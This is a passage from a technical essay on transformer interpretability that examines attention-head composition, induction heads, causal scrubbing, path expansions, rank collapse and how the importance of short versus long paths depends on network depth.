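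The term with first-layer output on both sides matters in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The query can't come from the masked token itself because its identity is hidden. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that a first-layer head copies the identity of a neighbouring token to each of two positions, the masked one and the one holding the answer. The induction head then matches the two copied identities. Some induction heads match on the token before the masked position, and others on the token after it.

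### Truncating the scores

The repeated-run ablation leaves all of these terms intact. The variant suggested earlier would remove the terms with first-layer output in the key, because it keeps the recorded queries but computes the second layer's keys from the embedding alone. It then recomputes the softmax and computes the values from the full residual stream, so any rise in the loss comes only from the change in where the second-layer heads attend.

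Suppose that in the sequence A B C A B, K-composition adds 5 to the attention score of C, the token after the earlier B, and all other terms are zero. The induction head at the final B then gives C a weight of e^5/(e^5 + 4), or about 0.97. Without K-composition, each of the five positions gets a weight of 0.2. A and B each occupy two positions, so a head that copies whatever it attends to now raises their logits twice as much as C's. The head then predicts the wrong token, even though its contribution to the logits is still a single-head term.

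In a deeper model, run t could compute the keys from the outputs saved in run t − 1, so that the keys contain paths through at most t heads. The result would be harder to interpret than truncated logits. Each score multiplies a query by a key, so keeping paths through one head on each side also keeps terms that involve two heads. Because of the softmax, a term that raises every position's score equally has no effect.

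Adhikari made this kind of cut in the two-layer model trained on the indirect-object puzzle. Removing the first layer's output from the keys did much less damage than removing it from the queries or values. Judging by the attention maps, this is because the first-layer head gathers information about the names at the position of the repeated name, and the second-layer head, at the final position, attends mainly to that position and collects the result. The content passes through two heads, whereas in induction the first head only labels a position. Adhikari therefore concludes that the model relies heavily on Q- and V-composition.

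The one-layer model that solves the same puzzle without composition needs both of its heads. With only one, it gives each of the two names a probability of about 50%. Two heads are enough because the repeated name is always in the same place, so a head can find it by position. Adhikari reports that accuracy falls to about 70% in a model trained without positional embeddings. Induction, by contrast, requires finding a position by what came before it, wherever it occurs in the text.

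### What induction heads need to see

Redwood Research tested the standard account of induction heads on an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads. Its method, causal scrubbing, takes everything a hypothesis treats as irrelevant and replaces it with values from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss stays the same.

The model had two induction heads and one clear previous-token head. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to predict better than bigram statistics. Running both induction heads on an unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each test then restored some of the heads' real inputs, and its score is the share of the 0.053 increase that this removed. The researchers scrubbed the queries, keys and values separately and then together.

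| What the induction heads could see | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard account:** the current token in queries and values, and the previous token in keys, through the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| **Average attention:** also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| **Three tokens:** also the last three tokens, in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
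| **Real patterns:** three tokens, plus the unaltered outputs of four first-layer heads in queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| **Self-attention:** three tokens, with three heads treated in queries as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| **Exceptions:** self-attention, plus a simple rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

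The values column is relevant to path order because, under the standard account, the values contain nothing real from the first layer, which disables every virtual head that ends in one of the two induction heads. This lost 10% of the gap, or about 0.005. Letting the values include the average effect of first-layer heads attending to their own position recovered most of that. A head that attends to its own position moves no information between positions, but it changes how the stream represents the token, and the induction head's weights seem to have adapted to the change. Such a path counts as order 2 even though the content has moved only once.

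The queries depended on the first layer far more than in the standard account. Much of the missing input came from three heads that attend to all copies of the current token. Every copy has the same embedding, so the output is about the same as if these heads attended only to the current position. Treating them that way recovered 97%, which suggests much of this Q-composition re-encodes the current token and adds little about the rest of the text.

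Some of the composition brings in context. Letting queries and keys depend on three tokens instead of one raised the joint score from 62% to 76%, probably because the heads match on more than one token. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at the second "urs", both that token and the "D" before it match the earlier occurrence. The additional composition in Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram fits this explanation.

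In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or about 36%, and the joint score was 35%. Errors in the queries, keys and values therefore compound, as expected for a head that has to both find the right position and copy the right content. The scores would be lower over all tokens, because the researchers selected tokens where induction helps most.

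### Composition in deeper models

Induction also depends on previous-token heads in models with more layers and MLPs. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion active parameters and tested them on synthetic repeated sequences. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing a matched set of random heads did not reduce accuracy in either model. In OLMoE, accuracy fell from 4.8% to 0.3%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.3%. Accuracy fell in all three models, but they could barely do the task to begin with.

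Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, examined what an MLP contributes to the circuit in models with 12 layers and 127 million parameters. Zeroing the first MLP's output cut a previous-token head's average attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's attention to the correct position from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average instead gave 1.00 and 0.80. Both heads therefore need little more from this MLP than a constant vector, which a previous-token head can use to attend by position alone. Zeroing the first layer's attention left the previous-token head intact but reduced the induction head's figure to 0.22, so here too the induction head needs more from the first layer than the standard account describes.

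Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand in an otherwise random model and then trained the model on English text. After 30 million words, its perplexity was 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model that started fully random, a difference of about 0.23 nats. Composition through attention patterns can therefore improve predictions on ordinary text considerably. However, this difference measures the benefit of starting with the circuit, not how much worse a trained model would perform if the circuit were removed. In their experiments with pre-trained models, the benefit shrank once the models that started random had formed their own induction heads.

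Longer chains exist too. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 solves the original indirect-object puzzle in English. Their method passes credit for a prediction backwards through the model and separates what reaches each head through its queries, keys and values. Over 100 prompts, it recovered three links that Wang and colleagues had established in 2023 by intervening on the model:

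- Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. They appeared in 98% of the traces, with a median rank of 3 among the contributing heads.
- Induction heads feed the values of S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name (96%, median rank 2).
- S-inhibition heads feed the queries of name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the output (100%, median rank 1).

Four heads in a row take part, but if we set the MLP layers aside, the name that reaches the output has passed through only the name mover, so it still counts as a single-head term. Induction heads affect S-inhibition heads through V-composition, but the information passed along ends up in a query, so this use of V-composition doesn't appear in the expansion of the logits either.

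These rankings leave out the first layer's heads, which receive a lot of credit on every prompt, even when no name repeats. With them included, the previous-token heads drop from rank 3 to rank 7. Credit also doesn't measure causal effect, so Chen and colleagues removed individual components' outputs from the input of all later attention layers in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each layer, removing components with higher key-side scores generally did more damage, with average rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. This confirms that later attention depends on earlier components in models up to that size, but the removals affected queries, keys and values together, so they can't isolate K-composition.

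Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start with one head attending from one position to another. They split every earlier component's output along the directions that the head's W_QK matrix reads, and remove the most influential pieces until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They then repeat the procedure for each attention head that produced one of those pieces. For the indirect-object puzzle, the resulting graphs had on average 154 links in the smallest GPT-2 and 215 in Google's Gemma-2 2B. For choosing a gendered pronoun, they had only 28 and 7, respectively. The amount of composition behind a model's attention therefore varies widely between tasks. There may be more composition than the graphs show, because the method doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal.

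The same head can also attend for different reasons. Franco and colleagues found that when the answer to the puzzle is the second name mentioned, four heads in GPT-2 mark it as the second item of a pair, and another head writes a matching signal at the final position. The name mover's attention then depends on K- and Q-composition at once. When the answer comes first, the same name mover relies on other signals. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, so they are only suggestive.

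Two studies that split weight matrices into simpler components show the matching in finer detail. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), an induction head matched a query component for names with a key component for tokens that follow a name, and editing both components removed the induction pattern entirely. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a third-layer head that attends to an opening angle bracket. Its query combines output from the first layer's MLP with information about a closing bracket carried by second-layer attention.

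Kamath and colleagues found a looser form of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". Earlier heads mark the first "Sally" as a token that came after "Aunt", as in the small models. The heads that later attend to "Sally" respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the feature for aunt and uncle names from the keys of 3–10% of the heads stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When the other heads' attention patterns were frozen, removing it from fewer than half as many heads was enough, probably because unfrozen heads can compensate by changing where they attend.

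### The claim that truncation supports

For the two-layer language model, the ablation supports the claim that deleting all the terms in which content passes through two heads raises the average loss only slightly if every attention pattern stays as it was in the full model. With 12 heads per layer, the deletion reduces the description of what content the model moves from 169 terms to 25. It doesn't shorten the description of where the model attends, because each of the 12 second-layer heads still has 169 terms in its own attention score, for a total of 2,028.

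## Short and long paths in six-layer attention networks

A two-layer model has no paths above order 2, so ablating its paths can't test longer ones. Dong and colleagues had already tried to test longer paths in March 2021, several months before Elhage and colleagues published their framework. They mainly studied why attention needs skip connections, which let information bypass a layer. They proved a theorem about networks without skip connections, extended it by argument to networks that have them, and tested paths of each order in three small six-layer models. They concluded that a transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths", but the theorem doesn't establish this, and the test supports a weaker claim.

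### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

Dong and colleagues write each path as P X W, where the rows of X are the input tokens' vectors, P is the product of the attention patterns along the path and W is the product of the OV matrices. Each attention pattern is row-stochastic (it has no negative entries and each row sums to one), and so is any product of them. A path of any length therefore replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the input vectors, multiplied by W.

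Repeated averaging tends to make the vectors alike. Suppose each of two tokens gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. One layer halves the difference between their vectors, and ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold. Anthonisse and Tijms showed in 1977 that products of row-stochastic matrices can converge exponentially to identical rows, as in this example.

Dong and colleagues derived a much faster rate for attention, because its patterns depend on the vectors that it averages. They write each token's vector as a common vector x plus a deviation, and collect the deviations in a matrix R. For one layer, the argument runs as follows:

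1. Expand the attention score between positions i and j. Any term that doesn't depend on j drops out in the softmax. A term that depends only on j gives every position the same attention weights. Only R_i W_QK R_jᵀ/√d, where d is the length of a query vector, makes the weights differ between positions, and it contains the deviations twice.
2. Average the vectors with these weights. The common vector x comes through unchanged because the weights sum to one. The outputs differ only because different weights give different mixtures of the deviations, which brings in R a third time.
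3. Apply the OV matrices and add up the H heads. This contributes a constant factor.

If r is the size of R before the layer, its size afterwards is at most c r³, where c = 4βH/√d and β limits the size of the heads' weight matrices. Over L layers this becomes

r_L ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r_0^(3^L).

The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential. With c = 1 and a starting size of 0.5, the upper limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. With a starting size of 2, the limit grows to 8 and then 512, so it no longer guarantees collapse. In their experiments, collapse occurred under a much wider range of conditions than the limit guarantees.

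The proof of Dong and colleagues' original bound multiplies an entry-by-entry inequality by R. This step is valid only if R has no negative entries, but R's entries are deviations from a common vector and usually have both signs. In a revised version of the paper, they multiply c by a further factor, γ, which depends on the attention weights, so the guarantee no longer depends only on the size of the deviations and the model's weights.

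### What skip connections change

Skip connections add paths of every order below L. The direct path passes the deviations on at full size, and Dong and colleagues use it to prove that infinitely many settings of the weights avoid collapse at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so the attention layers add nothing. This proves that a network with skip connections can avoid collapse, but not that trained networks do. Nor does it prove that short paths are the reason, which they offer as a hypothesis. They also derive an upper limit on the deviations, which they describe as "vacuously large", and leave a tight lower limit as an open problem.

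The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Dong and colleagues ran three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections, the tokens' vectors rapidly became alike in all three models, both before and after training. Keeping the MLP layers didn't seem to help, but the researchers caution that those layers were receiving inputs very different from those they were trained on.

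In a smaller experiment, they trained a one-layer model to follow two arcs of a circle and then applied it repeatedly to its own output. With neither skip connections nor an MLP, the two traces converged, although this was hardly visible in the widest model. Adding either component slowed or stopped the convergence. *Force without transmission* (2026) similarly reports that weakening the skip connection caused collapse in networks with 9 to 11 million parameters. When the skip connection was intact, larger initial weights or gradually increasing weight decay did not cause collapse.

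*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) claims a general proof that skip connections obstruct collapse without help from MLP layers. The theorem states that one attention layer with a skip connection raises the rank (the number of independent directions among the tokens' vectors) of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. But these inputs themselves form a set of measure zero, so a theorem that allows exceptions of measure zero could fail for all of them. If all the vectors are identical, for example, attention returns identical vectors with or without a skip connection. Rank is also a poor measure of collapse, because vectors that are almost identical can still have full rank. Cirrincione also cites a later result that skip connections can fail to prevent collapse unless the weights are large.

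Layer normalization complicates the theory further. Dong and colleagues argue that it plays no role, but their algebra rescales each feature across all tokens, while layer normalization rescales each token's vector separately. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues reanalysed the problem in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), they found that attention with layer normalization can settle at any rank from one to full, and that limiting each token's attention to a few others slows the collapse. Cirrincione adds that, for some classes of value matrices, the collapse remains exponential even with layer normalization.

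None of these results measures how much of a prediction comes from short paths. Dong and colleagues argue from the theorem that because long paths collapse, a network with skip connections must behave like an ensemble of shallow networks, as others had already proposed for residual image networks. Their argument has a gap, because the cubic rate arises when each layer computes its attention patterns from vectors that earlier layers have already made more alike. With skip connections, later layers compute their patterns from the full residual stream, where the tokens can still differ widely. The patterns along a long path can then differ between positions as much as those along a short one, and only ordinary averaging makes the tokens more alike.

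Even ordinary averaging has little effect when heads attend sharply. For example, six previous-token heads in a row form a path that moves information from six tokens back, without averaging except at the first few positions of the text. A path that does produce identical rows isn't necessarily small or useless. It adds the same vector at every position, which can't distinguish the positions but can still carry information about the text as a whole.

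### The path test

The theorem does not show how much of a transformer's behaviour its shortest paths explain, so answering that requires experiments. Dong and colleagues trained three six-layer models, each on a task that requires a label for every token.

| Task | Training data | Labels | Heads per layer | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 500 English sentences of 128 tokens | random, one of two for each token | 2 | 250 |
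| Sorting | 1,000 sequences of 8 letters from a ten-letter alphabet | each letter's place in alphabetical order | 2 | 48 |
| Convex hull | 10,000 sets of 10 points in the plane | whether each point lies on the set's outer boundary | 3 | 84 |

The labels in the memorization task are random, so a model can only store them. The task therefore measures capacity rather than the ability to generalize.

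The researchers trained each model normally, with all its heads active. They then drew a random set of paths of a chosen order, summed their outputs, normalized the sum and used it alone to predict the labels. They tried sets of different sizes and repeated each measurement five times.

Order-1 paths reached accuracies above 0.8 for memorization, 0.6 for sorting and 0.65 for the convex hull task. Longer paths did little better than guessing, which for the convex hull task means always choosing the more common label. The gap between short and long paths was smaller on that task, but the long paths' accuracy varied much more between repetitions. Dong and colleagues report that accuracy fell in the same way with path order across model sizes.

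The direct path contained no useful information in any of the tasks. The researchers suggest that this is because it has access to only one token. That is plausible for the convex hull, because they shifted each set of points by a random amount, so one point's coordinates reveal little about whether it lies on the boundary. It is less convincing for sorting. A letter near the start of the alphabet usually belongs near the front of the sequence, so a model without attention could learn to beat random guessing. The direct path in the trained model apparently did not learn to do this. An isolated path's score therefore depends on how training distributed the computation among the paths, as well as on what information the path could use. The same problem affects run 0 of the two-layer ablation.

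### Scoring paths alone and adding them up

In the memorization model, a sum of order-1 paths, which go through one head each, was enough to recover most of the labels. The low scores of the longer paths are much harder to interpret, partly because there are so many of these paths.

| Path order | 6 layers of 2 heads | 6 layers of 3 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 60 | 135 |
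| 3 | 160 | 540 |
| 4 | 240 | 1,215 |
| 5 | 192 | 1,458 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 |
| All orders | 729 | 4,096 |

With two heads per layer, a sample of 12 different paths of each order contains every order-1 path but only 5% of the 240 order-4 paths, so it compares a complete sum with a small part of another. If each order-4 path carried a weak signal plus independent noise, the signal would grow in proportion to the number of paths and the noise only with its square root. The sum of all 240 paths would then have about 4.5 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the sample, so long paths that look useless in a small sample could be quite accurate together.

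Normalizing the sum also discards its magnitude, which matters for truncation. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change its choice. The test therefore measures whether a sum of paths gives the right label the highest score, not whether the sum is large enough to change the full model's prediction.

Even scoring a complete, unnormalized sum of paths on its own would not show how much of a model's behaviour those paths explain. Suppose a model predicts the correct label, +1 or −1, from the sign of its output. Its short paths add up to the label plus an error, which is 0 half of the time and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. Its long paths add up to minus that error.

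| Paths included | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short paths only | label + error | 75% |
| Long paths only | −error | 50% |
| All paths | label | 100% |

On their own, the long paths carry no information about the label and score exactly at chance, yet removing them lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points. If the long paths instead only repeated what the short ones already predict, they would score well alone, and removing them would not lower accuracy. A path's accuracy in isolation therefore puts no lower or upper limit on how much it adds to the other paths.

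The repeated-run ablation measures what longer paths add to shorter ones. On a six-layer attention-only model, it would take eight runs to find the accuracy at every truncation from order 0 to order 6. These models have only 729 or 4,096 paths, so adding them up one by one would also be feasible. Dong and colleagues report neither calculation, so their test doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose without their long paths.

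It is also unclear whether the tested models had MLP layers. Dong and colleagues define a transformer as attention layers with an MLP block after each, and write that they trained "the transformer" on each task. But their formula for a path's output contains only attention patterns and weight matrices, and they never explain how they handled any MLP layers. If the models had none, the paths' outputs add up exactly to the model's output. If the models had MLP layers and the test left them out, the isolated paths lacked layers that had been present throughout training. If the test kept them, the paths' outputs don't add up to the model's output, because MLP layers are non-linear.

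It is also unclear how the attention patterns were computed. The formula implies that they come from a run of the full model. If the procedure instead ran each path as a separate small network, the later heads would compute their patterns from vectors that the earlier heads had already made similar. The fast collapse described by the theorem would then return, and long paths would look worse than they are in the full model.

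In an appendix, Dong and colleagues counted the paths in several well-known models and hypothesized that models in which long paths predominate are less efficient. Their most extreme example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and they noted that other researchers had matched its performance with far smaller models. But those smaller models could have been more efficient for many other reasons, and the number of long paths doesn't measure how much those paths contribute.

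### Interaction between paths

Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) give an example of paths that fail alone but have very different effects in combination, in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*. They trained a network to classify sequences by how often they switch between two hidden states, with a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7 at each step. The network receives only noisy versions of the states. It has two layers with two heads each and no skip connections, so it has four paths.

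The researchers designed the query and key weights of one head in each layer so that the path through both heads could solve the task. The other two heads had random query and key weights. The designed path alone reached about 94% accuracy, while each of the other three paths scored about 50%, which is chance. Two of these three made the network worse when combined with the designed path. The third, which passes through either both random heads or one of each kind, improved the network by helping to filter out noise, and this benefit was clearer when the data were noisier. Testing each path only in isolation would not have distinguished the three.

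The theory explains these effects through the similarity that a network assigns to two inputs, because its prediction for a new input is based on the training examples that it treats as similar. This similarity, called the kernel, is a weighted sum over pairs of paths:

K(a, b) = (1/H^L) Σ_π,π′ U_ππ′ C_ππ′(a, b).

C_ππ′ compares what path π extracts from input a with what path π′ extracts from input b. The weight U_ππ′ measures how closely the learned value weights of the two paths align. If the network is very wide compared with the number of training examples, U becomes the identity matrix, which leaves only the comparisons of each path with itself, all weighted equally. The two harmful paths then lower accuracy below that of the designed path alone. In narrower networks, learning adjusts U to fit the task, suppressing the harmful paths and giving the designed path and the noise-filtering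 path opposing weights so that one can correct the other.

The model differs from those of Dong and colleagues in several ways. It has no skip connections, so every path has the same order and the theory can't compare short paths with long ones. Every head computes its attention pattern from the original input instead of the output of the layer below. This rules out both the Q- and K-composition that induction heads need and the feedback behind the cubic collapse. There are no MLP layers. The query and key weights stay fixed, and the theory describes how the remaining weights learn by Bayesian averaging over many possible settings instead of following one training run. The theory's results become exact only as the width and the number of examples both grow towards infinity in a fixed ratio.

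"Alone" also means something different here. Tiberi and colleagues consider networks built from one path or a chosen set of paths, with value weights learned for that set. Dong and colleagues extract paths from a network trained with all of them. The 2024 result therefore concerns what a set of paths can learn together, while truncation concerns what a trained network loses when some paths are removed. The logical point holds in both settings because each prediction depends on the combined output.

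Tiberi and colleagues found related interactions on a less artificial task, matching a handwritten character to one of two examples. Their network had two layers of four heads, giving 16 paths, and its query and key weights came from ordinary training. The learned weights were correlated mainly between paths that share a first-layer head, and the same grouping appeared qualitatively in the normally trained network. They then ranked the heads by the total weight in U of the paths through each one and removed the lowest two. Accuracy on new characters fell only slightly, although this deleted seven or eight of the 16 paths.

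## How the balance between short and long paths shifts with depth

The two-layer ablation and the six-layer path tests used shallow networks, whereas Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers. How much its many long paths matter depends on how large their contributions are and whether those contributions add up or cancel. A simple model shows the effect of each factor.

### A model with a single step size

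Suppose that every layer reads the residual stream and adds a change whose size is a fixed fraction e of what it read. A path through k layers then has size e^k relative to the direct path, and there are (L choose k) such paths. In an attention-only model, counting layers gives the same order as counting heads. If all the changes point in the same direction, their sizes add, and order k has the total size

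(L choose k) × e^k.

All the orders together come to (1 + e)^L.

With two layers and e = 0.3, orders 0, 1 and 2 have sizes 1, 0.6 and 0.09, so orders 0 and 1 make up 95% of the total. With 32 layers and e = 0.1, orders 0 to 2 make up only 43%, even though each step is a third as large. A single order-3 path has a size of 0.001, but there are 4,960 of them, and their total size equals that of the 496 order-2 paths.

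If the changes point in unrelated directions, the squares of their sizes add instead, as in Pythagoras' theorem. Order k then contributes (L choose k) × e^(2k) to the total squared size, and orders 0 to 2 account for over 99% of that total in the same 32-layer network.

| Path order | 2 layers, e = 0.3, same direction | 32 layers, e = 0.1, same direction | 32 layers, e = 0.1, unrelated directions (share of squared size) |
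|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 5% | 73% |
| 1 | 36% | 15% | 23% |
| 2 | 5% | 23% | 3.6% |
| 3 | none | 23% | 0.4% |
| 4 or more | none | 33% | 0.03% |

Squared shares make the last column look slightly better than it is. Orders 3 and above hold 0.4% of the squared size, but dropping them would change the output by 6% of its length. In the aligned case, dropping them would remove 57% of the output's length.

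A layer can also subtract part of the signal it reads. If each of 32 layers shrinks the signal by a tenth, the output is 0.9^32, or about 0.034 times the input. Counting only the paths that pass through at most two layers gives 1 − 3.2 + 4.96 = 2.76, about 80 times too large, because it omits the longer paths that cancel most of this sum.

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and don't measure any real network. In this arithmetic, alignment between terms matters as much as the size of each step, and depth alone doesn't determine the balance. If the changes align and e stays at 0.1, going from 32 to 64 layers cuts the share of orders 0 to 2 from 43% to 6%. If e instead halves to 0.05 as the depth doubles, the share falls only to 41%.

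### Step sizes and alignment in real networks

Some residual networks are designed to scale down each layer's output as the total number of layers grows. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expanded residual networks by order and found about n^k/k! terms of order k in a network with n layers. Multiplying each layer's output by 1/n offsets the growth in the number of terms, so the combined contribution of order k falls off as 1/k! at any depth. Multiplying by 1/√n instead gives the higher orders more weight.

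Dherin and Munn trained image classifiers without normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. At 10 layers, the 1/√n and 1/n scalings gave almost the same accuracy, but at 1,000 layers 1/√n reached 86.8% and 1/n only 81.5%. They suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher orders too much. However, 1/√n also makes every order-1 term larger, so the comparison doesn't show which orders improved the accuracy.

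Training can produce both small steps and strong alignment. *Residual Alignment* (2024) examined the Jacobian of each block in trained image networks, the matrix describing how a small change in the block's input affects its output. The most amplified directions lined up across blocks, and the largest amplification was about 1/depth. Without skip connections, the alignment disappeared. In the simple model, 32 aligned layers with steps of 1/32 leave 93% of the total in orders 0 to 2, so short paths can still account for most of the total under strong alignment if the steps are small enough.

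*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) provides the closest published measurement to the simple model. It splits the Jacobian of a whole network by path order. The network had 48 MLP blocks with random weights and no attention, so a path's order is the number of MLP blocks it passes through. The order-3 part of the Jacobian was the largest. Multiplying each block's output by 1/√48 moved the peak to order 0.

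This network, like most current transformers, normalizes the input to each block but not the stream itself. Each block adds a change of roughly constant size to a growing stream, so the step relative to the stream shrinks with depth. Everett derives a formula that gives a relative step of about 0.71 for the first block and 0.14 for the last. If the steps have these sizes and unrelated directions, the simple model gives an average order of 3.0, which agrees with the measured peak. Doubling the depth to 96 blocks would raise the average only to 3.7.

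With random weights, the blocks' Jacobians point in unrelated directions, but training partly aligns them. Everett compared the MLP blocks of two GPT-2 models before and after training, using one prompt. After training, the average cosine similarity between two blocks' Jacobians was 0.18 in the smallest model and 0.15 in the next larger one, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The summed Jacobians were 1.78 and 2.23 times as large as they would be if the directions were unrelated, compared with 3.26 and 4.59 times if they were perfectly aligned.

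A weak similarity brings the sum to about half its maximum because it applies to every pair of blocks, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the depth. The measurement covers only order-1 terms. If alignment also halved the strength of each additional step in longer paths, orders 0 to 2 would hold 81% in the 32-layer example, compared with 43% if the directions were fully aligned and over 99% if they were unrelated.

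Steps in a large language model can be far bigger than 0.1. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and subtracted the part due to the skip connection. The remainder was 96% as large as the full Jacobian in early layers and 52% as large in late ones. If the two parts point in unrelated directions, the layer's own contribution is about 3.6 times as large as the skip part early on and 0.6 times as large near the end. A few strongly amplified directions can dominate these figures, so the figures don't give the step size for a typical signal. Each layer also received only one token at a time, so attention couldn't move anything between positions.

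They also compared the 64 directions that each layer writes most strongly with the 64 that the next layer reads most strongly. The overlap was at or near chance in all three language models they tested, so adjacent layers are not specially tuned to amplify each other through these directions. This fits the simple model's assumption that step sizes multiply along a path. The comparison doesn't show whether the outputs of different paths reinforce each other.

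### "Short" paths in a 110-layer image network

The idea that deep networks work mainly through short paths predates transformers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers built from modules with skip connections. A network with n modules has 2^n paths, since each path either goes through or skips each module. Their main example has 110 layers grouped into 54 modules, and over 95% of its paths use between 19 and 35 of them.

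Veit and colleagues first deleted modules from a trained residual network without retraining it. Deleting any one module hardly affected accuracy, apart from a modest loss for the few that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer from VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error rose smoothly as they deleted more modules or shuffled more of them. They concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose combined prediction doesn't depend strongly on any one member.

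With ten modules deleted, the error was only around 20%. The researchers attribute this to the many fairly short paths that survive. By their formula, the share of paths of length x that survive d deletions is (n − d choose x)/(n choose x). For ten deletions, this gives 34% of the paths through 5 modules, 8% of those through 11 and 1.5% of those through 17. The network therefore kept working after losing most of the paths in the range they consider important. That suggests redundancy but, as with deleting a single attention head, doesn't separate the effects of short paths from those of long ones.

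To study the effect of path length itself, they measured gradients, the signals that travel backwards through a network during training and determine how its weights change. They sampled paths of a given length, sent the gradient back along each one alone, and recorded its size at the input. The size fell roughly exponentially with path length. They then multiplied the average size at each length by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

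Paths of 10 to 34 layers are short compared with the full 110, but longer than the paths of order 0, 1 or 2 that truncation would keep. The simple model reproduces the measured range if the changes align and each module passes on about 0.26 of the gradient it receives. The average path then goes through 11 modules. Paths through 5 to 17 modules contribute about 97% of the total, and paths of order 0 to 2 contribute only about 0.05%.

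This result also assumes that the paths' gradients all point the same way, because only then does multiplying their average size by the number of paths give their combined size. If the gradients pointed in unrelated directions, then with the same step of 0.26, the average path would be 3.3 modules long, and orders 0 to 2 would hold 35% of the squared size. Veit and colleagues sampled paths one at a time, so they didn't measure how the gradients combine.

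They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch of images, which makes the average path 11.5 modules long. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. Training therefore didn't need gradients from the longest paths. The finished network may still use those paths to make predictions, because a module trained through short paths can still process the outputs of many earlier modules.

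Results from other image networks are less uniform. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) repeats the gradient measurement and also finds much smaller gradients on long paths in three standard networks, with 101, 110 and 152 layers. In a fourth network, designed for the paper, gradients are more similar across path lengths. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) weights paths by their gradients during the last 20 rounds of training and finds that shorter paths tend to dominate, but leaves open what happens at greater depth.

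In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) tested whether a shallow network could replace a deep one. They put several functions side by side in each block, much like the heads in an attention layer, and kept the number of parameters about the same as in a 110-layer network. With 14 layers and ten functions per block, the error was 6.42%, close to the deep network's 6.37%. With 8 layers and 23 functions per block, it rose to 7.37%. The 14-layer network has six blocks, so no path goes through more than six functions, while the 8-layer network allows only three. Six steps in sequence were thus enough for this task, but three were too few, at least at this size. The result shows what a shallow network can learn, though, not how much worse a deep one would perform if truncated.

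Abdi and Nahavandi also proposed that the range of important path lengths grows more slowly than depth, because gradients shrink exponentially along a path. In the simple model with a fixed step size, the average order grows in proportion to depth. It grows more slowly only if the steps shrink as layers are added.

### How loss falls with depth in language models

Recent work on language models finds such shrinking steps. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, asked how much extra layers improve a language model and how they do it. They compared three accounts:

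- **Compositional assembly:** each layer builds more abstract features from those below it, for example going from grammar to meaning to reasoning.
- **Procedural assembly:** the layers approximate a smooth process in small steps, and more layers follow the curve more closely.
- **Ensemble averaging:** many layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel.

To relate loss to depth, they used results reconstructed from about 200 training runs of the Chinchilla language models and fitted the formula

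loss = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L_0,

where m is the width of the residual stream, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training data, and L_0 is the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent for depth, α_ℓ, was 1.2 ± 0.3. An exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth, while the other parts stay the same. The fit left out the 40 runs with the highest loss, most of them from early in training. Predictions from the formula were off by 0.4% on average.

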